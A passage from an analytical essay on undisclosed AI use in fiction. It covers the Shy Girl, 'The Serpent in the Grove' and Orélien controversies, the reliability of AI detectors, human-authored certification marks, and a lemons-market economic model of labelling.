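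Readers can also mark a work down for a good reason but get the facts wrong. Someone who marks Carla's novel down for lack of effort is judging it fairly. If the same label leads her to mark Ben's down equally, her reason is still sensible, but she is wrong about how much effort went into it. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers penalized a person working with AI about as much as AI alone, so this mistake may be common.

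We can test these reasons by checking whether a reader applies them to people too. If she objects to AI stories because they take no effort, she should also object to a story that its author dashed off in an afternoon. If she objects to insincerity, a copywriter's verses about somebody else's grief should bother her. Researchers could label the same story as a year's work by a person, an afternoon's work by a person, or the output of a model. If readers rated it lower only when it was labeled as a model's, effort would not be their real objection.

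The timing of disclosure also matters. A reader who has finished a book can judge its prose directly, so she would be wrong to mark it down merely because AI prose is often dull. The reader who learned after a week that a model had written the story might say that its sentences now seem clumsy. She can check that by rereading, and, as Goodman would expect, she may find faults she missed. But if she says she thought somebody remembered the kitchen in the story, rereading won't help, because her mistake was about the author.

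*The Frame Is the Work*, a recent essay on AI art, argues that disclosure is part of a work. It imagines two artists who each train a model on twenty years of their own pictures, generate a thousand images, and sign prints of the best dozen. Only one of them says how she made the prints. Although the prints could be identical, the essay concludes that they are different kinds of object, and that the undisclosed one is closer to a forgery.

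Dutton's example of the improviser supports part of this, since the silent artist misrepresents what she did. But the essay's further claim that the aesthetic question and the disclosure question are really one is too strong, because a seller's silence can wrong a buyer without changing the work. If a café owner loses the card explaining how an artist made a print, the next buyer may be misled, but the print is no worse as art.

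Near the end, the essay's author discloses that a model redrafted some of its sentences. This doesn't change the quality of the reasoning, so a reader who then found the logic weaker would be mistaken. The essay also opens with a conversation in a café, where a woman looking at greeting cards says it would disturb her to learn that nobody had made them. That scene is evidence of what people care about only if the conversation really happened. The author says the scene did not come from the model, and readers have to take that on trust.

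## Novels and prize stories suspected of hidden AI use

In 2025 and 2026, readers suspected hidden AI use in two novels and a prize-winning short story. People had bought or praised all three works before the accusations began, and all three authors denied having a model write for them.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Its heroine, broke and depressed, agrees to live as a rich man's pet if he cancels her debts. The Washington Times (2026) mentions positive early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads. Orbit, a Hachette imprint, bought the novel.

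In mid-2025, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor argued that the prose of the horror novel *Shy Girl* looked AI-generated. According to Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, the user complained that nearly every noun had an adjective, many actions came with similes, descriptions came in threes, and certain words kept recurring. The discussion spread to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* reports that Hachette still released the book in Britain in November 2025 and that it sold 1,800 print copies there. One reported estimate was that as much as 78% of the text was AI-generated.

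In March 2026, *The New York Times* took its own evidence to Hachette. A day later, the publisher cancelled the novel's American edition, which was weeks from release, and discontinued the British one. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had been raising the alarm for months by then. Hachette said it had reviewed the text thoroughly and at length, so the review presumably began before the newspaper contacted it. It also said it asks authors to disclose any AI use, according to countercraft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*.

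Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She told the *Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version had used AI tools, and that her mental health was "at an all time low". Hachette has not said what its review found. Nobody has established how much of the novel's text a model wrote, who added it, or whether Ballard knew.

The 78% figure can't settle the last two questions. Such a percentage is normally the share of a text that software classifies as AI, not the probability that the author cheated. If Ballard's account is true, parts of *Shy Girl* are AI-generated in the sense used here, but she could not have disclosed something she didn't know. Her answer to Hachette's question to authors would then have been honest but wrong.

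The withdrawal doesn't settle the matter either. Wall suggests Hachette may have feared it couldn't copyright the book in the United States. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman thinks publishers exaggerate this problem, since the US Copyright Office accepts human works that include AI-generated material. She notes that Simon & Schuster published Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* with his AI use disclosed.

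### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize names five regional winners each year and picks an overall winner from among them. In May 2026 the British literary magazine *Granta* posted the regional winners online, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The judge Sharma Taylor had called its language "sublime". Scroll.in reports that the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then picked out passages that seemed typical of ChatGPT. Compact's *The AI Serpent in the Literary Grove* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated.

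*Granta* has no say in who wins the prize, which the Commonwealth Foundation organizes. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown the story to the chatbot Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also said that a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land were the parts most likely to be human, because they were oddly specific. Rausing left the stories online while the foundation investigated. She added that "perhaps we never will know" and that AI-based criticism of these writers might be biased.

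The research on frontier models described earlier found that the leading ones now recognize AI prose about as well as specialist software, although Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) made fun of asking one AI to detect another. The better objection is that *Granta* published a single answer from Claude without indicating how often Claude gets such questions wrong.

Nazir insists that the story is his own work. He says he dictates into an Android phone and makes few edits by keyboard because chronic health problems make it hard to type at a desk, according to AInauten's *Granta stops publishing short story award winners over AI controversy*. The Foundation questioned all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026). It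 cleared them all on June 22. On July 1 it named Nazir the overall winner, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*. *Granta* stopped publishing the prize's winners.

The Foundation had seen Nazir's drafts, which his accusers had not, and drafts are better evidence than style of how someone wrote a story. But a determined cheat could fake them, and the Foundation was reviewing its own prize. The best evidence on the other side comes from Jenna Russell, a researcher at Pangram, who said that no stories before 2025 appeared to be AI-written, according to Scroll.in. If the software mistook Caribbean or other Commonwealth styles for a chatbot's, it should have flagged some of the earlier winners too. That makes a general bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the software was right about Nazir.

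### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien's first novel, whose title means "It was either that or dying", follows a Haitian refugee to Quebec. Orélien has said it draws on his departure from Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. It won the Prix du Roman Fnac and was in the running for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award. In September 2026, a social media account called "Balance ton Claude" alleged that Pangram had found excerpts to be almost entirely AI-written, according to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026).

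Orélien and his publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, began documenting how he had written the book, but he gave this up in October, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026). Boréal then had outside analysts examine successive versions of the manuscript. They found signs of AI in the metadata of some versions, the information in a file about how it was created or changed. On October 21, after the Goncourt jury had dropped the book, Boréal broke with Orélien and said it would not reprint the novel. It also admitted that it didn't know how much AI had contributed and would probably never find out.

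Orélien says he began the novel in 2017, finished a first draft in 2019 and used AI only for research. He replied, "The book was written by me" (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026). He wrote that people who attributed his text to a machine had questioned not only his standing as a writer "but also my humanity". He has also admitted plagiarism in some early work and apologized for it. That damages his credibility, but it is not evidence that a model wrote the novel.

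The metadata is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it may show that a file went through an AI tool without showing what the tool did. A writer who had a model correct her spelling might leave the same trace as one who had it write the first draft. A complete draft from 2019 would help Orélien a great deal, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, though it wouldn't rule out later rewriting by a model. If he had such a draft, he would have a strong reason to produce it, but he may have lost the files or grown tired of defending himself, so his decision to stop is not a confession.

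On November 13, the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled a translation it had planned for spring 2027. idowa's *Rowohlt streicht Übersetzung von Orélien-Buch* (2026) quotes the publisher's explanation that literary writing remains tied to the author's own creative achievement, and that undisclosed use of generative AI undermines the claim to authorship. Knipphals (2026) writes in *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*, an article in the newspaper *taz*, that Rowohlt had taken some time to decide. The article's headline calls the book an AI-written novel, but Boréal could not establish that AI wrote it.

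### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers train a program on many texts whose origin they know, and it learns which patterns of wording are more common in the AI ones. It then scores each new text and gives a verdict based on a threshold the developers chose. With a long text, it can score each passage separately and report what share crossed the threshold. It has no information about how the author worked, so it infers authorship from style, as the Reddit user did, but with far more examples to go on.

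Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer human texts as AI (false positives) but miss more AI texts (false negatives). In *AI-Generated Short Story Wins Regional Commonwealth Prize, Sparking Controversy*, Redford reports Mollick's view that detectors tend towards false negatives. If so, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Passing the test is weak evidence that an author didn't use AI, especially since software has missed nearly all the output of models trained on one writer's books.

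The number of false accusations also depends on how many honest writers' stories the detector checks. If a tenth of the 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth prize had been AI-generated, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human stories would flag about 70 of them, along with nearly all of the 780 or so AI-generated ones. About one accusation in twelve would then be false. At the false-positive rate from Pangram's internal test, 9 in 100,000, the detector would probably flag one human story or none.

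Pangram's average false-positive rate may not apply to a disputed story, however. Mollick tested "The Serpent in the Grove" after other readers had said it sounded like ChatGPT, and human stories that sound that way are probably also the ones the software is most likely to mislabel as AI. Pangram also measured the rate on English texts, and Orélien writes in French.

Some writers are certainly accused of using AI for prose they wrote themselves. Janny Wurts is the clearest example, because her story is known to be her own work. In Mark Lawrence's public test, a large majority of voters decided that AI had written it. Software can make the same mistake. In a comment on Friedman's article, a new novelist describes an author who ran her own writing through Pangram, which rated it 70% AI. Only the author's word supports this, but it is plausible, since even a program with an error rate of 9 in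 100,000 would wrongly flag 90 of every million human texts it checked.

Friedman hasn't found anyone who says they rely on software alone for a verdict. Microcosm Publishing uses Pangram to help enforce its ban on AI, and Friedman describes such programs as a way of flagging work for a person to review. In the disputes over Nazir and Orélien, people published the software's results weeks before the review. Reviewers also have to decide how much AI is too much. Friedman asks whether a result of 23% should disqualify a work, and how an organization would choose the cutoff.

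### Coral Hart and Amazon's rule

The romance novelist Coral Hart has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, about one every two days, under 21 pen names, according to a *Guardian* article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). She puts her earnings in the "high six figures". Hart publishes through Kindle Unlimited, an Amazon subscription service that pays authors for each page read, so she earns little from novels that people abandon after a chapter. Her income suggests that many subscribers keep reading, but it doesn't show that they would do so if they knew she used AI, or that they prefer her AI novels to human ones.

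Hart teaches courses on producing books with AI and advises authors not to disclose that they used it unless the law requires them to. She says authors who disclose it "get death threats, they get called names, they're ousted".

Amazon requires authors who use its self-publishing service to tell it about AI-generated work, but not AI-assisted work. Buyers don't see these declarations. The rule covers text, images and translations, and it applies again when an author republishes a changed book. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) says the requirement was still in force in November 2026.

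An author can therefore obey Amazon's rule and still follow Hart's advice, since telling Amazon doesn't expose her to the hostility Hart describes. This may make authors more willing to tell the truth, but it doesn't help customers who want to avoid AI novels. Those customers may come across such novels often. The *Guardian* article cites an estimate by Tuhin Chakrabarty's team that about a fifth of recently self-published books are at least 25% AI-generated.

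Contracts that require disclosure don't always work either. Over nine months, Molly Gage, a non-fiction editor who wrote to Friedman, worked with nine authors whose contracts required them to disclose AI use. None did at first, but when an editor or reviewer asked directly, five said they had used it. Nine authors are too few to generalize from, but here a direct question from someone who had read the manuscript evidently worked better than the contract.

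Hart's warning also has exceptions. Luke Stoffel, who is dyslexic, used ChatGPT on a memoir he had begun in 2016, at first only to correct his grammar but later to help develop the story. He has been open about this, and says the judges of the 2026 IBPA Book Awards knew about it when they gave the memoir a prize. But his AI use is part of the book's subject, and the awards don't prohibit it, so a romance writer who disclosed AI use on her cover could expect less sympathy.

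### Accusation in place of disclosure

If sellers don't tell readers which books are AI-generated, readers who care have to judge mostly from the prose. O'Sullivan, in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, argues that reading is no longer enough to establish who wrote a text. An accusation takes a minute to post, but answering it may mean finding years of notes and drafts. Nazir had enough material to satisfy the Foundation, but a writer who deletes her drafts or keeps revising one file might have nothing to show.

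Accusations put some pressure on authors to be honest, but they affect some authors more than others. Suppose disclosing AI use would cost an author half her sales and being exposed would cost her all of them. She would then earn more on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was more than one half. If she has 21 equally successful pen names and readers expose one, she loses less than 5% of her income, provided nobody connects it to the others. Ballard and Orélien, by contrast, each had only one reputation to lose. Public suspicion is therefore least effective against those who produce the most AI-generated books.

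Suspicion also affects writers who don't use AI. In a *New York Times* essay quoted by Currier (2026), the novelist Andrea Bartz dreads the question "Did you actually write this?" Another of Friedman's correspondents, Leslie Truex, knows an author whose editor wanted her to cut the metaphors and similes from a story because they might look like AI. The request had nothing to do with the story's quality. If many editors did this, human writers would move away from the style people currently associate with chatbots, and models could later learn to imitate the new one.

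Under a disclosure duty, readers could still suspect an author of lying, so the accusations would continue. But the duty would give readers a definite statement to test, and a publisher could penalize a false one without deciding how much AI is acceptable in a novel. A human-made mark might similarly help an honest author if someone checks the evidence behind it.

### Prose, deception or AI itself

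The first complaints about *Shy Girl* were about the writing, and *Publishers Weekly* called the book "lackluster". But Hachette had bought the novel and sold it in Britain for four months before withdrawing it in March, so bad writing can't explain the withdrawal. Opinions of Nazir's story differed more sharply. The judges admired its precision, while New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) found in it the "failure of irony" that the critic associates with all AI prose. Friedman thinks the jokes about the regional winners' bad writing reflect on the judges' taste, not on AI. She would judge writers by their output and leave the process to them.

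If the winner of a contest meant for human writing hid their use of AI, the other entrants could reasonably object. The runner-up has unfairly lost a prize, even if the winning story is superb. The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger for prizes than for ordinary sales, because a novel on sale doesn't displace one particular rival.

Orélien's novel is the best evidence that people object to AI writing for reasons other than quality. Boréal says it chose the book because "it moved us deeply", and neither publisher gave poor writing as a reason for dropping it. Rowohlt specifically criticized undisclosed use, which suggests it objected to deception. But it also said that literary writing is tied to the author's own creative achievement, so it might have refused the novel even if Orélien had said that a model wrote it.

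The hostility Hart describes is aimed at authors who have disclosed their AI use, so it can't be a reaction to deception. These critics object to the use itself, often because companies trained their models on writers' books without permission, and a label on the cover wouldn't change that. Seventy prominent authors asked the five biggest publishers to promise never to release books "created by a machine", and the publishers made no such promise.

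The German survey *KI in Büchern* (2026) suggests that the wider public is less hostile. In it, 72% of respondents wanted books to carry a label if AI had been used, but 79% approved of using AI to translate them. Three in ten would read a book written entirely by AI. Those readers may not see a label as a warning, and some might use it to find such books.

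## Human-made marks and the economics of a market where buyers cannot tell

Writers who work without AI have a reason to say so before anyone accuses them of using it. Writers' organizations in three countries now offer them a human-made mark, a logo with the words "Human Authored". The Authors Guild, the largest professional organization for writers in the United States, introduced it in January 2025. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version in March 2026, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November.

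### Who may use the logo

At first the Guild certified only single-author books by its own members. In early 2026 it opened the scheme to anyone whose book comes out in the United States, with a limit of ten titles per author per year unless it gives special permission. Publishers can buy certifications in bulk.

The British scheme is for members only, although *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) says the Society of Authors hopes to admit non-members and illustrated works. The Writers' Union of Canada also limits its scheme to members and excludes co-authored books, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Both organizations accept only books from 2020 onwards. The Canadian union's *Human Authored Program* says this is because machine writing was rare or non-existent before then.

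| | Authors Guild | Society of Authors | Writers' Union of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may register | Any author, but non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity | Members | Members |
| Which books | Books published in the US, and unpublished ones | Books from 2020 onwards | Books from 2020 onwards by one author |
| What the author signs | A license agreement | A declaration | A legal declaration |
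| AI for outlining | Only "at a very high level" | Allowed | Allowed |

The organizations that offer the logo also support a duty to disclose AI use. The Authors Guild agrees that AI-generated books are the ones that should be labeled, and has campaigned for a law requiring this since 2023, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. The Society of Authors blames its government for not making technology companies label AI output, as the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) reports.

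### Which uses of AI they allow

All three schemes focus mainly on who wrote the text. Anna, who had a model correct her spelling, can use the logo, but Carla, who published a model's output unedited, can't. The Guild refuses certification to authors who use AI to rewrite full sentences, because it allows only a very small amount of AI text. Dana, who had a model improve every paragraph of her draft, therefore can't use the logo, although Amazon doesn't require her to disclose anything.

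The Authors Guild tightened its rules during 2026. An earlier edition of its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* included a sentence allowing AI for brainstorming, outlining and any other purpose except generating text, which the Guild later removed. Its current FAQ says that developing characters or plot with AI is outside the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the model's words appear in the book. However, the definition of "Human Authored" still refers only to the text, so an author who took her plot from a model might go against the spirit of the scheme without clearly breaking her agreement.

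She would not have this worry in Britain. *AI and Copyright*, a note on the scheme by the law firm Wiggin, lists brainstorming and research among the permitted uses of AI. Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, objects that planning a novel with AI may compromise its humanity as much as writing it with AI would. Readers who value invention above style could reasonably agree. But a stricter rule would be harder to enforce, because a plot taken from AI may leave little trace in the sentences. It might also exclude many writers. Waring cites University of Cambridge research in which 33% of authors said they had used AI to some extent, mostly for non-creative tasks.

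### Promises and penalties

None of the three organizations reads a book to decide whether a person wrote it. The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test. An earlier version of its FAQ said the Guild might require books to pass a detector if it found a fair and reliable one. Detectors have missed nearly all the output of models trained on a single author's work, so the lack of a reliable test is a fair reason not to certify books by software. It is a weaker reason to avoid software altogether, because a detector with few false positives could still catch people who merely prompted a chatbot.

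The Guild relies on the threat of legal action to deter misuse of its logo. Anyone who displays the logo without a license infringes a trademark. Someone who gets a license by lying also breaks a contract and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild says it needs at least one employee to watch for misuse, and it asks readers to report it. It expects to send warnings, ask shops to remove books and perhaps sue. It estimates that these costs could easily reach six figures. At $10 a title, it would take 10,000 paid registrations to raise $100,000, and members pay nothing to register.

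The Guild rejects the criticism that this is merely an honor system. It points out that every author who signs a publishing contract promises that the book is original, and publishers rely on that promise without checking. But publishers have more protection than readers do. They know whom to sue, and their editors may spend months working with the author. Even then the promise can be false, as it was with several of the authors Molly Gage worked with.

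The Canadian scheme also depends on the author's word. The Writers' Union won't advise members on whether a book qualifies, because members make the declaration based on what they know of their own process. John Degen, who worked on the scheme, defends this approach in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), a post in the newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room. Degen has years of drafts for a novel registered under the British scheme but doesn't want to take part in contests to prove anyone human. He sees the logo as a promise to readers, who can decide whether to trust it. That helps readers who already trust the author more than it helps someone browsing books by strangers, who can't tell a sincere promise from a false one.

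### Uptake and rival marks

By early 2026, members of the Authors Guild had added the logo to thousands of books. Dillon reports that by September more than 1,400 British authors had joined and had registered more than 2,000 books. In Canada, Degen writes, close to one hundred authors had registered by the morning after the launch. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels to almost 3,000* (2026) puts the union's membership at nearly 3,000, so about 3% had registered. These figures show that many authors want the logo, but they don't show whether book buyers notice it or pay more for books that carry it.

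A buyer who does look for such marks may find them confusing. Weatherbed (2026), in *Really, you made this without AI?*, counted at least 12, each with its own standard:

- Made by Human lets anyone download its badge and checks nothing.
- Not by AI requires at least 90% of a work to be human-made, but doesn't verify the claim.
- No-AI-Icon says it inspects works by eye and runs them through detection software.
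- Proof I Did It records the works it has verified on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards.

A blockchain can prevent someone from changing a certificate, but it can't ensure that the certificate was accurate to begin with. Most of the services that Weatherbed looked at ask creators to show sketches or drafts to a human auditor, which Weatherbed considers the most reliable method available, though laborious. Even a careful auditor can't stop someone from copying the badge. The head of one such service, Proudly Human, admits this but says buyers can easily check whether a badge is genuine.

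Publishers have also started to make collective promises. On October 9, 2026, eighteen German-language children's publishers, including Ravensburger and dtv, presented a shared label at the Frankfurt Book Fair. Its wording translates as "By people: written, designed, checked" (Hesse, 2026, *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein*). Unlike the Canadian declaration, the label covers a book's design, which matters a great deal in picture books.

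According to Entangled Text, Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket AI-free sticker was unworkable, and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. Their objection makes most sense if "AI-free" means no AI at any stage, because a publisher would then have to vouch for the author's research, the translator's dictionary, the spelling checker and the cover designer's software. A publisher can use a contract to ask about each of these separately, but readers learn the answers only if the publisher passes them on.

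### The lemons problem

The economic case for marks comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", and buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car, and owners of good cars may decide not to sell at that price. The lemons problem is this tendency of costlier goods to leave a market when buyers can't tell them from cheaper ones. De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art*, applies it to AI-generated art. Here the lemons are works that buyers would value less if they knew their origin, though they may look just as good as the others.

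Suppose buyers value a human-written novel at $10 and an AI-generated one at $4. A human author needs $7 a copy to keep writing, while AI novels cost very little to produce. Nobody can tell them apart, and buyers believe that a share *q* of the novels is human. A novel is then worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) to them on average, which simplifies to 4 + 6*q*. If sellers can charge that much, human authors earn the following:

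| Share of human novels | Price of any novel | Human author's profit per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.40 | $2.40 |
| 70% | $8.20 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $7.00 | $0 |
| 40% | $6.40 | −$0.60 |

Once the human share falls below one half, authors lose money on every copy and leave. Only AI novels remain, and the price drops to $4. A reader who would pay $10 for a human novel can no longer buy one, although some authors would write it for $7. Each missing sale wastes $3 of value that the reader and author could have shared.

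In practice, some authors would accept less money than others, so authors might leave the market gradually. Imagine 100 human novels whose authors need between $5 and $9 a copy, spread evenly over that range. Add 50 AI novels. Two-thirds of the novels are now human, so the price is $8, and the 25 authors who need more than $8 leave. That lowers the human share to 60% and the price to $7.60, so ten more leave. Fewer authors leave each time, and the departures eventually stop with about 50 human novels left and a price of $7.

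If the market starts with 60 AI novels instead of 50, every human author eventually leaves, rather than half of them. The first departures look much the same in both cases. A market like this could look fairly stable for some time and then decline quickly.

Real buyers know more than the buyers in this example. Someone who has read ten novels by Robin Hobb can rely on the name when choosing the eleventh. Art buyers have lived with forgeries for centuries, and De Cooman doubts that AI will make the art market collapse. De Cooman is mainly concerned that human artists will get less than buyers would pay if they knew a person had made the work. In the book market, new authors are probably most at risk, because readers haven't read their work before and have no reason to distinguish them from a new pen name on AI-written books.

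### What a mark has to cost

A trustworthy mark would let human authors sell at $10 again. At that price they earn $3 a copy before paying for the mark, so they can stay in the market if it costs them no more than $3 a copy. A false mark would raise an AI seller's price from $4 to $10, a gain of $6. To deter him, the fee for the mark and the expected penalty must together exceed $6 a copy.

The fee can't do this by itself, because if everyone pays the same amount, a fee high enough to deter cheats would drive out the honest authors first. The mark needs a cost that falls mainly on cheats. De Cooman takes the same requirement from the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, which explains how sellers can convince buyers of something the buyers can't observe. A warranty is a good signal for a used car because the seller of a bad car would pay for more repairs. But a buyer may own an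 AI-generated picture for years without learning where it came from, so a promise to refund her money would cost the seller little.

A penalty works only if the mark's owner can tell cheats from honest authors fairly well. Suppose the mark is free and a guilty finding costs an author the equivalent of $30 a copy. To deter cheats, the owner must catch more than 20% of them, so that the expected penalty exceeds the $6 a copy they gain by cheating. The owner must also wrongly convict no more than 10% of honest authors, because a 10% risk of losing $30 is an expected loss of $3 a copy, which is their entire profit. A higher penalty makes cheating less attractive but also does more harm to honest authors who are wrongly convicted.

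Penalties for misusing the Guild's mark would have to be large to deter cheating. Suppose the logo would bring a cheat an extra $1,000 from one novel, or $990 after the $10 fee. If his chance of being caught is 1%, he must expect a penalty of at least $99,000 to be deterred. If it is 10%, $9,900 is enough. The Guild's most useful protection may therefore be its limit of ten titles a year. Coral Hart, who according to Weatherbed produced more than 200 AI-generated novels in one year, could register fewer than one in twenty of them without special permission.

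A mark can still be useful if it doesn't stop every cheat. Suppose the mark is free and the expected penalty for using it falsely is only $4, so cheating is profitable at first. Cheats will keep adding marked novels until buyers become suspicious and will pay only $8 for one. At that price, a false mark brings in no more than the expected penalty. A third of the marked novels are then AI-generated, but human authors still earn $1 a copy. If the expected penalty were below $3, cheats would push the price of marked novels below $7 and human authors would leave the market.

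If most human authors used the mark, buyers would start to assume that an unmarked novel was AI-generated and would pay only $4 for it. This would hurt human authors outside the scheme, including co-authors, who aren't eligible. For now, far too few books carry the mark for that assumption to be reasonable.

### If buyers do not mind

The example assumes that buyers value human novels much more than AI novels. If they valued both at $10, the average value would be $10 whatever the mixture, so uncertainty about origin would not affect the price and there would be no lemons problem. Human authors could still lose their living. If an AI novel costs $1 to produce, competition among its sellers may push the price well below the $7 that human authors need. Labels would not change this, because buyers who like both kinds equally would still choose the cheaper one. A government might still want to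 support writers, but it would need to use a grant or a tax.

Competition on cost also matters when buyers prefer human work. So far, sellers have been able to charge as much as buyers would pay. If competition pushes the price of an AI novel down to $1, someone who values it at $4 gains $3 by buying it. She will choose a human novel worth $10 to her only if she gains at least as much, so its author can charge no more than $7, which just covers the author's costs. If AI novels fell to 50 cents, the author could charge only $6.50 and would have to stop, even with perfect labels. Labels can therefore save human authors only if the extra value buyers place on human work is at least the extra cost of producing it.

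A small preference for human work wouldn't cause the lemons problem either. If buyers valued an AI novel at $8, being unable to tell it from a human one would never push the price of an unlabeled novel below $8, and authors who needed $7 could stay in the market. Buyers' uncertainty can drive human authors out only if buyers value AI novels at less than those authors' costs. The experiments on ratings and bids give little reason to think the average reader of short fiction sees such a large gap, although pop listeners did bid less for songs once they knew AI had made them.

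Some readers might still care strongly whether a human wrote a novel. Suppose novels cost $8 and most people value human and AI novels equally at $10, but one reader values AI novels at only $4. She will buy an unlabeled novel only if she thinks at least two-thirds of them are human. If the share falls below that, she will stop buying novels by new authors while everyone else keeps buying them. A human-made mark would then help a dissatisfied minority of buyers, and the number of human authors who left the market would be a poor measure of how many such buyers there were.

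De Cooman's evidence that origin affects the price of visual art includes *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy after Leonardo da Vinci and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a genuine Leonardo. The example shows buyers paying for authorship, but restorers had also worked on the painting between the two sales. Leonardo's name also adds far more to the price than the fact that a human painted it.

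Auction prices of AI art are more relevant. In 2018 *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, by the French collective Obvious, sold for $432,000, which was 43 times its highest estimate. Of the four later works that De Cooman examined, two sold within their estimates, one sold for $16,250 against a highest estimate of $12,000, and one didn't sell. De Cooman thinks the excitement has passed but acknowledges that five auctions can't establish a trend. These prices also can't be compared with what the same bidders would have paid for similar human work, and that difference is what matters for the lemons problem.

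### Why honest sellers can't simply speak up

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that sellers of better goods will disclose their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose five novelists used AI to different degrees, and readers would pay $10, $8.50, $7, $5.50 and $4 for their novels if they knew how much AI each had used. If all five stay silent, readers pay the average, $7. The novelist whose book would sell for $10 then gains by telling readers that she used no AI.

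Her announcement lowers the average value of the other four to $6.25, so the author of the $8.50 novel now gains by disclosing too. The remaining three average $5.50, so the author of the $7 novel also discloses. The last two average $4.75, so the author of the $5.50 novel does the same. Only the author of the $4 novel is left, and readers can work out why he is silent. If this theory held for novels, a disclosure duty would be unnecessary because readers could already identify AI-generated work by its author's silence.

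But it works only if sellers can prove what they disclose. A farmer can have a laboratory test her honey for added sugar, but an author who says she used no AI is making a claim about everything she did over months of work, and readers can't confirm it from the finished text. Carla can make the same claim just as easily. Readers who understand this will give neither claim much weight, so the first author has little to gain by making hers, and the sequence never starts.

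The theory also requires sellers to know the facts, which Mia Ballard says she didn't, and to be able to disclose them at little cost. An audit of drafts may cost more than a modestly successful novel would gain from it. In that case, readers can't assume that an author without a certificate has something to hide.

Authors who didn't use AI may want to prove it, but they lack the evidence. Those who did could easily prove it by publishing their conversations with the model, but in a market that penalizes AI they would rather keep them private.

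Human authorship is easier to prove in some arts than in others. De Cooman suggests that painters and sculptors attach a sped-up video of themselves at work, but acknowledges that a video of a writer typing would prove nothing, because the writer could be copying from another screen. Drafts helped to clear Jamir Nazir, but they are valuable as proof only as long as faking them convincingly is harder than keeping them.

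An old forgery case suggests a more demanding test. In 1896 the Louvre bought a gold tiara that it believed was ancient. A goldsmith named Israel Rouchomowsky later said he had made it for dealers who sold it as an antique without his knowledge. When the museum's expert didn't believe him, he showed photographs from his studio and recreated small details of the tiara without looking at it. A novelist accused of using AI could similarly write a new scene under supervision. This would be reasonable for a major prize but too expensive for every novel in a shop, and some good writers would do badly under those conditions.

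### Borrowing a test from customs law

Every mark also needs a rule for works that a person and a model made together. De Cooman proposes adapting the European Union's customs rule for products made in more than one country. Under that rule, a product originates in the country where it underwent its last substantial processing. That processing must be economically justified and must result in a new product or represent an important stage of manufacture. The rule is meant to stop companies from doing nearly all the work in one country and finishing the product in another to get a lower tariff.

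By analogy, a final polish by a person wouldn't make a picture human-made. De Cooman would call it human-made only if the person's contribution was substantial compared with the machine's, and doubts that sorting or assembling a model's output would be enough. Carla's novel would therefore count as the machine's, while Ben's might count as human-made because he spent months rewriting it. The model worked last on Dana's novel, so it may have made the last substantial change.

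This would reverse Amazon's treatment of Ben and Dana. The customs test gives the more sensible result for readers who care who decided the final wording. It would be less satisfying to readers who care who had the original idea, because Dana conceived her own novel and Ben may have taken his story from the model.

Deciding what counts as substantial is difficult. European courts have allowed customs officials to use a percentage of the product's value, and De Cooman suggests that one could similarly measure what human editing adds. But the value of a novel can depend on the label that the test is supposed to determine. Suppose the model's draft of Ben's novel would sell for $4. If readers would pay $10 for the rewritten version when they believe it is human-made, Ben has added 60% of its value and might pass the test. If they would pay only $5 once they know that AI wrote the draft, he has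 added 20% and might fail.

Counting changed words would avoid this circularity, but it would give Ben more credit for replacing a hundred adjectives than for cutting the chapter that spoiled the plot. De Cooman also recommends keeping a record of the prompts, settings and intermediate versions, and of what the person contributed at each stage. The record could help the artist claim copyright, and it would let buyers apply their own standard, which a simple "human" or "AI" label can't do. However, few people choosing a paperback would want to read it.

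### Do human sellers leave?

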